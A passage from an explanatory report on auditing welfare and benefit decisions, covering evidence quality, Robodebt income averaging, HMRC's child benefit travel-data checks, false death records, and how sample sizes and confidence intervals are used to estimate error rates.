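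| Annual total held by the tax authority | Very low | Official, but covers twelve months |
| £7,240 in the agency's database | None | Copied from a scan that the reviewer can read directly |

The annual total ranks low because it doesn't show how much the person earned in March. It can still rule out a monthly figure in extreme cases, since a person who earned £900 in the whole year cannot have earned £1,500 in March. The database entry adds no further evidence, even if three other departments hold the same figure, because all four records were copied from one scan.

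A payroll entry sent directly outranks a payslip from the claimant because of who has held each record. For the same reason, when former members of the American armed forces claim unemployment benefit, investigators compare the claimant's copy of the discharge document with the federal record to make sure that nobody has altered the copy.

How sources rank depends on the fact being checked. A birth certificate is excellent evidence of Ana's age but doesn't show where she lives now. Direct knowledge can also matter more than independence. SNAP reviewers generally avoid relatives as witnesses, but if a man works for his father for cash and has no payslips, the father is the best source. Any ranking includes only the available records, so even the top one may be false.

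### Wrong then or wrong in fact

Suppose the law counts overtime in the month when it was worked, and Ana's employer discovers in May that it left £400 of overtime out of her March pay. Her March earnings were therefore £1,640, which is over the limit. The agency's decision to stop her benefit was wrong given what was known then, because the payslip it held showed £1,240, but the decision happened to be right in fact. If the agency had read the payslip correctly and kept paying her, its decision would have been right given what was known then but wrong in fact.

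The first standard is fair for judging the agency's work, since nobody there could have known in March about a correction made in May. It is also fair for deciding whether to penalise Ana, who honestly reported the figure on her payslip. But what was known has to include what the agency should have known, such as the contents of a letter it received and never opened, because otherwise an agency could improve its record by ignoring its post.

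The second standard is fair for deciding what a person was entitled to. If a man's missing payslip turns up and shows that he qualified, he should get the money even if the agency made no mistake. An overpayment is harder to resolve. Even if the facts show that Ana received too much, whether she should repay money she accepted and spent in good faith depends on the programme's law.

SNAP reviewers calculate both kinds of error for households that receive benefits. They first compare the benefit with the household's actual circumstances in the sample month. If the difference exceeds the tolerance, they recalculate the benefit from the circumstances staff should have used. This second calculation leaves out, for example, changes the household did not have to report. The smaller error goes into the statistics.

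In one of the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's examples, a household received $140 too little by the first calculation and $70 too much by the second, so the official error is a $70 overpayment. This is defensible as a measure of the state's work, but it means the statistics record an overpayment for a household that received too little.

Reviews of refusals and terminations can be narrower. Delaware Health and Social Services says these are mostly desk reviews without client contact, and tells reviewers to judge the decision on the circumstances known from the case record. A household whose payslip was lost in the post could therefore count as correctly refused even though it qualified. Such a review measures how well the state handled the evidence it had, but doesn't show how many of the refused households were entitled to help.

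Under either standard, the reviewer needs a cut-off date for new evidence. An audit that measures an error rate should give every case the same interval, say 90 days after the decision. If it accepts all evidence received by the day of the audit, older decisions will look worse because corrections have had more time to arrive. Evidence that arrives after the cut-off should still lead to a correction, including any repayment, if the law allows one.

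### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments, shows what can happen when an agency uses a record that covers the wrong period. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government later put the number of victims at more than 500,000 in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

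Australian benefits depend on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's figure covered a whole year. For many people, the Department of Human Services spread the annual income evenly across the year. It then based the debt on the difference between this average and the income they had reported while on benefit, as social policy professor Peter Whiteford explained in the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

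In this simplified, invented example, Liam earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year. He then loses his job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights and receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight. The benefit would fall by 50 cents for every dollar he earned above $150 in a fortnight.

| Liam's 13 fortnights on benefit | From his payslips | From averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
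| Earnings above $150 | $0 | $850 |
| Reduction in benefit per fortnight | $0 | $425 |
| Debt for 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,525 |

Liam's annual income is $26,000, and dividing it by 26 gives the $1,000. The annual figure is accurate and belongs to the right person, so comparing it with the tax record would reveal no error. The mistake is assuming he earned the same amount every fortnight.

Mia also earned $26,000, but at a steady $1,000 a fortnight. She claimed the benefit for 13 of those fortnights and declared no earnings, so she does owe $5,525. The tax office's total is the same for both, and only records for each fortnight can show the difference. The mismatch between tax data and declared income was a good reason to look for payslips, but it could not prove a debt.

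Averaging can also hide real debts. Suppose Noah is on benefit all year, earns $300 in every second fortnight and declares nothing. His average is $150 a fortnight, so averaging shows no debt. But his benefit should have fallen by $75 in each of 13 fortnights, so he owes $975.

Averaging works only if earnings are steady. Whiteford wrote in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. A student who finishes a course and starts a job within the same tax year is in Liam's position. SNAP's ban on likely conclusions about fluctuating income guards against this kind of inference.

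The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by former judge Catherine Holmes, found in its *Report* (2023) that averaging as the scheme used it was neither accurate nor in line with the income rules of social security law. In her preface, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

The scheme also moved the burden of proof to recipients. They had to enter their old pay details or get records from employers, and if they did not, the system could use the averaged income against them, as BTW Media describes. Some of the alleged overpayments dated from the 2010–11 financial year, so a person might have needed payslips from five or more years earlier. Case checks normally involve asking people for records, but Robodebt treated a missing reply as confirmation of the average. In a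 proper check, Liam's case would have stayed unresolved until someone obtained his payslips, and the department would have had no debt to collect.

Several of the Commission's 57 recommendations address these problems. It proposed that the benefits agency should not pursue a debt while the person disputes it, unless the law expressly provides otherwise. It also recommended restoring a six-year limit on court action to recover debts. It called for agencies to let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and for the government to consider giving a body the power to audit such systems.

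Much earlier, while the scheme was still running, the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaging in numerous rulings, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The Commission recommended that senior officials be told of significant rulings like these and that the tribunal's successor publish them. The government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

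A class action was first settled in 2021, and group members received about $112 million in 2022. Their lawyers appealed in September 2024, using evidence the Commission had uncovered. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement that requires the government to pay a further $475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reported that about 125,000 registered claimants will share this money, which comes to roughly $3,800 each. The judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), lists among its subjects a "fiasco in public administration" and the failure of ministers and public servants to establish that the scheme was unlawful.

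### Decisions that rest on judgement

Liam's payslips are enough to decide his case because the legal test depends on a number. Other decisions require a judgement, such as whether a treatment is medically necessary. Suppose a health insurer refuses to cover two more weeks in a rehabilitation hospital for Tom, who has had a stroke. A reviewer can determine whether the insurer had the therapist's latest notes, whether those notes are about Tom, and whether the insurer applied his policy's definition of necessity. A failure in any of these is an ordinary error, which the reviewer can classify in the same way as Ana's.

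Even after the facts are settled, two competent doctors may disagree about whether Tom would recover as well at home. The reviewer can then ask whether a competent doctor could reasonably have refused the stay. A good way to find out is to have three doctors decide the case separately, without seeing the insurer's answer. If all three would have approved the stay, there is a strong case that the refusal was wrong.

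If the doctors disagree, the reviewer should record the case as a disagreement. Calling it unresolved would suggest that a missing document could settle it, but all three doctors read the same complete file. Tom's policy may settle it, for example by requiring the insurer to accept the treating doctor's opinion when the evidence is balanced.

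## When the source records are wrong, out of date or missing

Ana's reviewer trusted her payslip over the agency's database. But if her employer had credited her with a colleague's hours, the payslip and the database could have matched and both been wrong. A match with a source record shows that the agency copied the record correctly, but the record may still be false or fail to answer the legal question.

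### How records mislead

Some records show only what a person intended to do. Airlines send passengers' details to the British Home Office before departure, so a family that cancels on the morning of the flight can leave the same entry as a family that emigrates. One woman lost her child benefit over a flight she missed because she was in intensive care with sepsis, according to The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'*. The Home Office could not check whether she had left, because the UK does not currently collect border control data on departures.

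Other records were right once, but nobody updated them. An American citizenship record, for example, may still describe a naturalised citizen as a foreigner. Sometimes staff can see the mistake but have no way to fix it. In October 2024 the Home Office introduced Helios, a border watch-list system in which only the owner of the source data could correct an entry. ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) describes how border staff had no dedicated channel for reporting mistakes and were told to leave personal information out of their reports, so the records were almost impossible to identify. In the first ten days they sent 87 requests to the team that had corrected the old system, but that team could not change entries in Helios. A temporary reporting system opened a year later. By March 2026 staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents,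 and the Home Office had removed about 5,000 incorrect records.

A record can also belong to someone else. Maria lost her pension because of an entry based on another person's genuine death certificate. A reviewer who confirmed only that a certificate existed would have approved the decision.

Finally, an accurate record may not show what the decision depends on. Airlines supply passenger details for border control, while child benefit depends mainly on where a person ordinarily lives. Even an accurate record of three months abroad would not settle a claim, because government employees posted overseas and some families covered by international agreements still qualify.

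### A second record with its own origin

The remedy is to look for a second record with an independent origin, because whatever caused an error in the first is unlikely to have affected the second. For example, payroll data can be used to check travel records, since employers report wages for work done, independently of airline bookings.

Suppose travel data wrongly marks 100 families as having emigrated, and 40 of them include a claimant with a regular job in Britain. A payroll check can clear those 40. A second database that takes its entries from the same airline feed will repeat all 100 mistakes. To tell whether two records are independent, a reviewer has to ask who first recorded each fact and how they knew it. If both records come from the same person or feed, they count as one piece of evidence.

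Two good sources can also lose their independence if faulty matching links both to the wrong person. If an agency has the wrong National Insurance number for a claimant, it may retrieve a stranger's travel history and then the same stranger's payroll record. The two records will agree, but neither will be about the claimant, so the reviewer should confirm the identity in each source separately.

A current British job in payroll records is good evidence that someone lives in Britain, but the lack of one is weak evidence that they have emigrated. Self-employed people, full-time carers and unemployed people may live in Britain but have no wages for an employer to report.

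### Child benefit and the travel data

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. After the first claim, a family may have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so a family that emigrates without reporting it can keep receiving payments for years. In 2021 HMRC began discussing with the Home Office whether travel data could help find such families. According to the National Audit Office, the Home Office advised that the data could only be a starting point for enquiries.

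HMRC followed that advice at first in its 2024 pilot. From a random sample of 200,000 claimants, the Home Office identified 4,262 who appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then searched payroll records for signs that these people were still working in Britain. They allowed for gaps in pay, occupational pensions and employers with international operations, any of which could make an entry misleading. This check removed 527 people, or 12 percent of the matches, before HMRC contacted them. Other checks removed 79. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 as soon as it opened enquiries into them, and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

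HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025 without the initial payroll check. It had planned to use experienced compliance staff, but they were not available in time, and it judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. A workshop of operational and policy staff moved the check to the end of the process, with no formal assessment of the effect on eligible families.

The period covered by the data also grew from 12 months to five years, which HMRC had not planned. The share of claimants who matched stayed about the same as in the pilot, so HMRC noticed the change only after the expansion had begun. The longer period made the system more likely to flag an absence that ended before the child was born.

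HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries by October and again suspended each family's payments before hearing from them. It told the National Audit Office that staff, not software, decided to suspend payments. But the staff no longer had a payroll result to look at, and human involvement adds little protection if the official sees only the evidence that produced the flag.

HMRC sent families travelling to the European Economic Area, probably the majority, an untested 14-page form with 73 questions. Calls from claimants rose in early October, and around the middle of the month HMRC recognised that it had to act. It still opened more than 9,800 enquiries in the weeks beginning 13 and 20 October, before it stopped opening new ones at the end of the month.

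A simplified payroll check had cleared 5,327 families by mid-November, 38 percent of the 14,156 that HMRC had cleared by April 2026. Restoring the check earlier would therefore have spared thousands of families, but probably not most of those whose payments were wrongly suspended. The others needed a chance to reply before their payments stopped.

The results were worst in Northern Ireland, where the travel data had a known gap for returns over the land border. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants there and eventually confirmed that 744 (90 percent) were eligible, according to a letter to Parliament from its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026).

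### Comparing the pilot with the expansion

HMRC's own figure for the pilot was that 61 percent of enquiries found an ineligible claimant. That percentage leaves out everyone the payroll check had already removed, whereas the enquiries in the expansion included such people. The National Audit Office put them back to make the two stages more comparable:

| Outcome, as of April 2026 | Pilot | Expansion |
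|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 54 percent | 38 percent |
| Confirmed eligible through an enquiry | 34 percent | 37 percent |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 13 percent | 22 percent |
| Still open | None | 3 percent |

The fall from 54 to 38 percent does not measure how much worse the targeting became. During the expansion, HMRC began letting claimants confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents. HMRC attributes the lower rate to this change, and the auditors think it probably did make eligibility easier to establish. The later payroll check was also less rigorous than the pilot's and tended to favour the claimant, so some people who had left the UK may have kept their benefit.

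In the pilot, the stricter demand for documents may have pushed the rate the other way, because some eligible families could not or did not supply them. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that about 14 percent of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were overturned on appeal. The two percentages partly measure how hard it was to satisfy HMRC. To separate that effect from the quality of the data, auditors would need to reinvestigate a random sample of cases from both stages, using the same evidence standard.

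### How the published count changed

HMRC first disclosed that it had confirmed 3,673 families as eligible by the end of October 2025. A month later the figure was 14,994. By the end of December it was 17,048, or 71 percent of the families, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). The count rose partly because HMRC worked through more cases. It also rose because HMRC wrongly included cases that staff had assessed without opening an enquiry, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). In March 2026 HMRC cut the figure to about 13,700.

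The corrected series from Marks still shows a steady increase:

| Month | Eligible, as first published | Eligible, corrected | Ineligible, corrected | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,673 | 2,500 | 600 | 19 percent |
| November 2025 | 14,994 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 8 percent |
| December 2025 | 17,048 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 8 percent |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 41 percent |
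| July 2026 | 14,400 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 39 percent |

The ineligible share was low in November because eligible families had a strong reason to reply quickly and the payroll check cleared thousands of others at once. HMRC made most of its ineligibility findings in January and February. Anyone who treated the closed cases as typical would have concluded in November that the travel data was almost useless, and in February that it was correct in about two cases in five.

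After February the ineligible count fell by 300 as people supplied more evidence and HMRC reversed its decisions. In April HMRC put the ineligible share at 40 percent and the auditors put it at 38, mostly because the auditors counted 507 reopened cases as undecided.

### HMRC's case for the scheme

HMRC estimates that fraud and error in child benefit cost £270 million a year, about 2 percent of spending, and unreported moves abroad are a leading cause. HMRC could ask every family to reconfirm its eligibility regularly, but that would burden millions of people who have done nothing wrong. It says travel data lets it contact less than 2 percent of claimants instead. The pilot of these travel data checks also found a higher share of ineligible claimants than HMRC's other child benefit checks, in which about half of enquiries uncover fraud or error.

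The National Audit Office reports that HMRC estimated the pilot had prevented about £15 million in payments, while HMRC put the figure at £17 million in a letter of November 2025, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). Based on the pilot, HMRC projected gross savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the minimum of £3 that the government usually expects.

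The expansion has so far produced an estimated £60 million, compared with the £128 million HMRC had assumed for the first year. Marks now expects the long-term savings to fall short of the £350 million announced in 2024.

The £60 million comes to about £6,300 for each of the roughly 9,500 claimants then judged ineligible. At the current rate of £27.05 a week for a first child, that is more than four years of payments, so the estimate seems to assume that most of these families would otherwise have been paid for years. That is reasonable for a family that has emigrated with a young child. But for a family that still lives in Leeds and failed to answer a letter, the supposed saving is money it was entitled to.

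HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with several changes:

- Staff check payroll records before contacting anyone, and also look for evidence that the family qualifies under an international agreement.
- The travel data includes ferries and Channel Tunnel trains as well as flights.
- HMRC excludes Northern Irish claimants who travelled to the Republic, and cases in which the child was born after the absence.
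- Families have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and another month before it makes a final decision.
- The forms are shorter, and families can send evidence online.

At first HMRC opened only 50 enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff handled every case. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650, nearly half of them with a finding of ineligibility. That is a better rate than the 39 percent in the expansion. But more than four-fifths of the cases were still open, and the share could change a lot as they close, as the earlier figures show.

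The payroll check still cannot clear people who are self-employed or living on benefits, and The Detail reports that they make up the majority of cases. HMRC is also considering a longer look-back period to recover some of the lost savings, this time with a safeguard against absences that began before the family claimed.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is not enough to settle a case. People who apply for a benefit usually have to show that they qualify, which is reasonable because they tend to hold the payslips and birth certificates. When an agency wants to stop a benefit it has already granted, there is a good case for making the agency prove that something has changed.

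If HMRC had to prove every emigration without the family's help, it would pay child benefit to many absent families for years, because it has to work out from scattered records what the family already knows. A fair arrangement would let HMRC demand an answer once it has reasonable grounds to think a family has left, but require it to keep paying until the family has had a realistic chance to reply. Two more months of child benefit for a family with one child cost about £235. HMRC can try to recover that money if the family had left, but a family that depends on it may go without food or heating while waiting for a backdated payment.

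The agency should also ask for evidence that an innocent person could provide. During the expansion, HMRC asked families for return tickets, which those who had never travelled could not supply. The new form for destinations outside Europe lets people declare that they did not travel as planned, though they must still prove that they live in the UK.

### Silence after a letter

PublicTechnology reported that at the end of December 2025 HMRC had about 5,600 open cases in which claimants had not responded to its letters or calls, and that it treated these claimants as having left the country. Marks's figures do not separate findings based on evidence from findings based on a lack of response. The share of families that HMRC has shown to be ineligible could therefore be well below 39 percent.

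Claimants may fail to reply for many reasons other than emigration, including illness, lost post, poor English or fear of a 14-page form. Tina Pearson, a single parent in east Yorkshire, received a letter stating that she had moved to Spain. She had no passport and had never been there, so she took the letter for a scam and ignored it until her payment failed to arrive. The Detail reports that it took a week to reinstate her claim after she rang HMRC. If she had not noticed the missing money, HMRC could not have told from her silence whether she had emigrated.

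Across a large group, a failure to reply can still be evidence that a family has left. Suppose HMRC writes to 1,000 families, of whom 500 have emigrated. If 90 percent of those who left and 20 percent of those who stayed fail to reply, HMRC will hear nothing from 550 families, of whom 450 have gone and 100 are still in Britain. The chance that a family has left is therefore 82 percent if it doesn't reply, up from 50 percent before HMRC wrote. But HMRC cannot tell from the lack of a reply which 100 families it would be wrong to cut off. The calculation also depends on two response rates that an agency seldom knows.

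A reviewer who gets no answer should try contacting the family another way, such as by phone or text message, and look for records that a family living in Britain would normally have, such as a child's school attendance. If neither step shows whether the family has left, the case is unresolved. The agency may still need a rule for ending payments to people it cannot reach, but it should record the reason as "no reply" rather than "left the country". Auditors can then count these cases separately, and a family that gets in touch later does not have to disprove an accusation of fraud.

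### Living people recorded as dead

The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, recorded 5.6 million deaths in 2025. It later found that 12,504 of these people, or 0.22 percent, were alive, according to the SSA Office of Inspector General's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026). Some of these errors happen as Maria's did, when a technician processing a genuine death report enters the wrong Social Security number. Others begin with a false report from a relative, a bank or another government agency.

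According to CBS News, the SSA estimated in March 2025 that there were fewer than 10,000 such errors a year among more than 3 million reported deaths. The 2025 percentage looks reassuring partly because far more deaths were recorded that year. Out of 3 million deaths, 12,504 errors would be about 0.4 percent. The count also includes only the mistakes the SSA has discovered. A living person who draws no benefit may not learn she has been recorded as dead until a bank closes her account.

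When the US Social Security Administration (SSA) wrongly records a living person as dead, banks and other agencies can act on the mistake because the SSA shares its death records with them to help prevent fraud. If a bank, a tax office and a pension fund all list the same woman as dead, they may be repeating one typing error. Her appearance in person is better evidence than all three records, so the SSA's procedure calls for a face-to-face interview and proof of identity. Once the SSA has corrected its record, it gives her a letter to show to other organisations, which may already have acted on the error.

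The inspector general's staff examined a random sample of 175 people from the 24,219 beneficiaries whom the SSA had wrongly recorded as dead between 2020 and 2024. In two cases, technicians had failed to update the payment records to restore benefits. In another 78, or 45 percent of the sample, they had not documented why the SSA had recorded the death, why it had removed the entry, or both. The policy that subject-matter experts said technicians follow when correcting a false death does not direct them to the separate procedure requiring those notes. Without the notes, the SSA cannot tell whether a false death came from a single typing error or from a bank that has sent it hundreds of incorrect reports, which makes it harder to find the other people affected.

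## Estimating the error rate from a sample of cases

The Social Security Administration's inspector general found notes missing in 45 percent of the 175 files it reviewed. Because it had picked the files at random, it could apply that finding to all the beneficiaries covered by its review, with a margin of about 7 percentage points either way. A sample of that size works well for a fault in nearly half the files, but it is almost useless for a fault in one file per thousand, because there is an 84 percent chance that none of the 175 files will have it.

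### Drawing the files

In a simple random sample, every decision has the same chance of selection. To draw one, auditors need a complete list of decisions and software that picks from it at random. They should keep the software's starting value so that someone else can repeat the draw and confirm that nobody replaced an inconvenient file. A sample of complaints would probably overstate the error rate, because people who complain are more likely than others to have a wrong decision. The first 3,000 decisions of January could also be unrepresentative, as they may all come from one office or one version of the decision software.

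A selected file has to stay in the sample even if its documents are missing. If the auditors replace it with an easier one, they will measure the error rate only among cases with complete records. In SNAP, a state that reviews less than 98 percent of its required sample must submit a plan to correct this, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*.

### Meeting at least one error

Suppose a share p of all decisions is wrong. A file picked at random is then correct with probability 1 − p, and n files are all correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of meeting at least one error is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the invented agency, where p is 0.001 and each file takes half an hour, the formula gives these results:

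| Files read | Reviewer hours | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 10 percent |
| 500 | 250 | 39 percent |
| 1,000 | 500 | 63 percent |
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 95 percent |
| 4,600 | 2,300 | 99 percent |

A thousand files contain one error on average, but more than a third of such samples contain none.

Auditors who find no errors in a sample can rule out any error rate that would have given them less than a 5 percent chance of that result. The highest rate they can't rule out, p, satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where n is the number of files in the sample. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 500 files without an error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/500, or 0.6 percent. At the invented agency that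 would be 60,000 people, six times as many as it actually wronged.

Reviewers for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, found no eligibility errors in 492 sampled claims for newborns. CMS's *2025 Medicaid & CHIP Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2026) lists the error rate for this group as 0.00 percent, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.00 percent. But 492 claims cannot show that the rate is exactly zero. By the rule of three, it could be as high as about 0.6 percent, though the rule is only approximate here because CMS did not use a simple random sample.

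### Measuring the rate

When a sample does contain errors, auditors can calculate an exact confidence interval with a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For the invented agency, three errors in 3,000 files gave a 95 percent interval of 0.02 to 0.29 percent. If the true error rate were at the lower limit, only 2.5 percent of samples would contain three or more errors, and if it were at the upper limit, only 2.5 percent would contain three or fewer.

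The simpler textbook formula is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is now the rate in the sample. For the same three errors, it gives an interval from −0.01 to 0.21 percent. A negative error rate is impossible, and the upper limit is too low. CMS's tables also contain some negative lower limits, such as −0.11 percent for a group of 687 claims with two errors. Exact intervals avoid both problems, though they are often somewhat wider than necessary.

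The simple formula is accurate enough when a sample contains dozens of errors, so it is useful for planning. If the auditors want the margin to be no more than a fraction r of the true rate, they need about 1.96² × (1 − p) / (p × r²) files. For the invented agency's rate of one in a thousand, this comes to:

| Precision at 95 percent confidence | Files | Errors expected | Reviewer-years |
|---|---|---|---|
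| Within half of the true rate | 15,400 | 15 | 5 |
| Within a fifth | 96,000 | 96 | 30 |
| Within a tenth | 384,000 | 384 | 120 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many files. The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many errors turn up in the sample, so rare errors take more files to measure. If 10 percent of decisions were wrong, about 860 files would be enough to estimate the error rate to within a fifth of its true value.

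Thirty reviewer-years is a lot of work, but checking every decision would take 100 times as much. Many purposes also require less precision. An agency can tell whether its error rate is closer to 0.1 percent or 1 percent by checking 3,000 files.

### Why the size of the population hardly matters

None of these formulas contains the total number of decisions. If one decision in a thousand is wrong, each file drawn has a one in a thousand chance of being an error, whether the agency made a hundred thousand decisions or a billion. The total matters only when the sample includes a large share of the decisions, because uncertainty then remains about fewer files. The auditors can then divide the number of files, n, by 1 + n/N, where N is the total number of decisions.

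| Decisions a year | Chance that 3,000 files contain an error | Files for an estimate within a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 95 percent | 49,000 |
| 1 million | 95 percent | 88,000 |
| 10 million | 95 percent | 95,000 |
| 1 billion | 95 percent | 96,000 |

This helps large agencies, because an adequate sample is a tiny part of their caseload. A town council with 100,000 decisions would have to read almost half of them to get the same precision. A large agency loses this advantage if it wants a separate figure for each region. If the invented agency had 20 regions with 500,000 decisions each, measuring the rate to within a fifth in every region would mean reading about 80,000 files per region, or about 500 reviewer-years of work in total.

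### An audit of automated survivor benefits

Auditors sometimes divide the decisions into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each to ensure they get enough files from a small group that interests them. Files from different groups can then represent different numbers of decisions, so each file is given a weight equal to the size of its group divided by the number of files drawn from that group. The auditors estimate the total number of errors by adding up the weights of the files that contain an error.

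The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used this method in *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026). The claims are for a monthly payment to the survivors of veterans whose deaths were linked to their military service. Software extracts data from scanned death certificates and application forms and applies fixed rules. If a claim meets all of them, the system can grant the benefit, start the payments and write to the survivor without human involvement. It passes every other claim to staff, so the auditors checked only grants and could not have found anyone the department had wrongly refused.

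The system made 8,488 such grants between September 2023 and August 2024. Early tests had suggested that mistakes were more likely when hypertension (high blood pressure) had caused or contributed to the death, so the auditors made those cases a separate stratum.

| Stratum | Grants | Files read | Weight per file | Files with a payment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 1,003 | 80 | about 12 | 5 |
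| All other causes of death | 7,485 | 80 | about 89 | 4 |

VA OIG did not publish the last two columns, but they can be calculated from its totals. The weights are slightly lower than 1,003/80 and 7,485/80 because some sampled grants were outside the scope of the review, which reduced the estimated population to 8,119.

Nearly all the decisions had a legal or procedural flaw. In all 160 files, the decision did not list the evidence as required. Most decisions mentioned only the death certificate, even when the system had also used evidence that the claimant was the surviving spouse. The letters used phrases such as "Proof of the Veteran's death" to describe evidence, without the form number or date of receipt that VA's manual requires. An analyst had reported in April 2020 that the decisions listed only the death certificate, but VA closed the report that month without changing the system.

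The rule of three can be applied here to compliant decisions instead of errors. Since none of the 160 sampled files complied, at most about 3/160 of all the decisions did, or 1.9 percent. At least 7,969 of the 8,119 decisions therefore had the flaw. This is VA OIG's published lower limit and the basis for its phrase "at least 8,000".

Despite these flaws, the evidence for most of the grants supported paying the benefit. Only nine files had a payment error. The errors included paying for a death unrelated to military service, failing to verify that the claimant was eligible, starting payments from the wrong date, and leaving out an allowance for survivors who need a caregiver, so some survivors received too little.

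Nine of the 160 sampled files had errors. Five of these have a weight of 12 and four have a weight of 89, which gives an estimate of 416 decisions with errors. VA OIG's unrounded weights give 418, or 5.1 percent of the decisions. Without weights, the estimate would have been 457, because hypertension cases made up a far larger share of the sample than of the population.

The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 124 to 713 decisions, or from 1.5 to 8.8 percent. According to a note in the report, the auditors used the Clopper-Pearson method. But the limits are equally far from the estimate of 418, as the simple formula would place them. A Clopper-Pearson interval based on so few errors would extend further above the estimate than below it.

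The summary states that "at least 2 percent" of decisions led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million. It omits the estimate of 418 decisions and the interval around it. A two-sided 90 percent interval allows a 5 percent risk of missing the true number at each end. Auditors who want only a lower limit can put the whole 10 percent at that end, which here raises the limit from 124 to 189 decisions, or 2.3 percent. VA OIG reported this limit because an estimate based on nine errors is highly variable. This protects the auditors from overstating the problem, but readers who take 2 percent as the estimated error rate will think the problem is less than half as large as the best estimate, which puts improper payments at $6.7 million. The summary would have been clearer with both the lower limit and the best estimate.

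The same 160 files were more than enough to measure a flaw present in every decision, but too few to measure one present in 1 in 20. Estimating the number of payment errors to within a fifth of the true figure, at 95 percent confidence, would have taken about 1,450 files. The choice of strata also made the estimate less precise. If the 160 files had been drawn at random from all the grants, the 90 percent margin would have been about 235 decisions instead of 294, because more of the files would have come from the much larger group.

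### The agency's objections

The Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), the part of VA that runs the system, only partly accepted the recommendation to bring its automated decisions into line with the law and the manual. It objected that the auditors had not explained in the report how they determined that hypertension claims were "more prone to error", or how the two strata compared. VA OIG replied that it had made no such finding. It had created the stratum to test an early suspicion, and had explained the method to VBA's chief of quality sampling at the start. VBA raised no concerns until its formal comments, and its quality staff agreed with the auditors about the errors they identified.

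VBA's question about the strata was still fair, and the auditors could have settled it by reporting the error rate for each stratum. The implied rates are 6 percent for hypertension claims (5 of 80) and 5 percent for the other cases (4 of 80). The exact 95 percent intervals, roughly 2 to 14 percent and 1 to 12 percent, overlap almost completely, so the sample gives no good reason to think that errors are more common in hypertension claims.

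VBA also maintained that its automated decisions "comply with all legal requirements". One dispute was about favourable findings, such as a finding that the death was connected with military service, which generally bind anyone who later decides the claim. VBA argued that the law sets no minimum number of these findings and does not say whether they belong in the decision or the letter. That might excuse a letter with only one or two findings, but the automated letters typically listed none from the survivor's own case and instead referred survivors to a general attachment about the legal criteria. VBA's staff had agreed with the auditors on this point in May 2025.

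The other dispute was about quality control. VBA's checklist for automated decisions covered whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and reached the right result. Unlike the checklist for manual decisions, it left out the legally required contents of the letter. VBA agreed to revise it but rejected making the two lists identical, because the manual one is designed to catch variation between human workers. VA OIG replied that the lists did not need to be identical, but that it wanted both kinds of decision to receive equal scrutiny.

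VBA has a point. Software that formats one letter correctly will probably format the next one correctly too, so rechecking the format in every file would waste time. But software that leaves out a required item can leave it out of thousands of letters, so someone has to check each item at least once after every change to the system.

In 159 of the 160 files, the decision lacked the long explanation that VA's manual then required. VA removed the requirement in March 2025, the month the auditors presented their preliminary findings, so the omission stopped counting as a flaw without any change to the software. The auditors later read 20 more decisions from September and October 2025 and found errors similar to those in the main sample, though 20 files are too few to show whether the rate had changed. VA OIG closed the recommendation on the checklist on 8 July 2026 but still lists the recommendation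 on legal compliance as open.

### Food assistance: a sample every month

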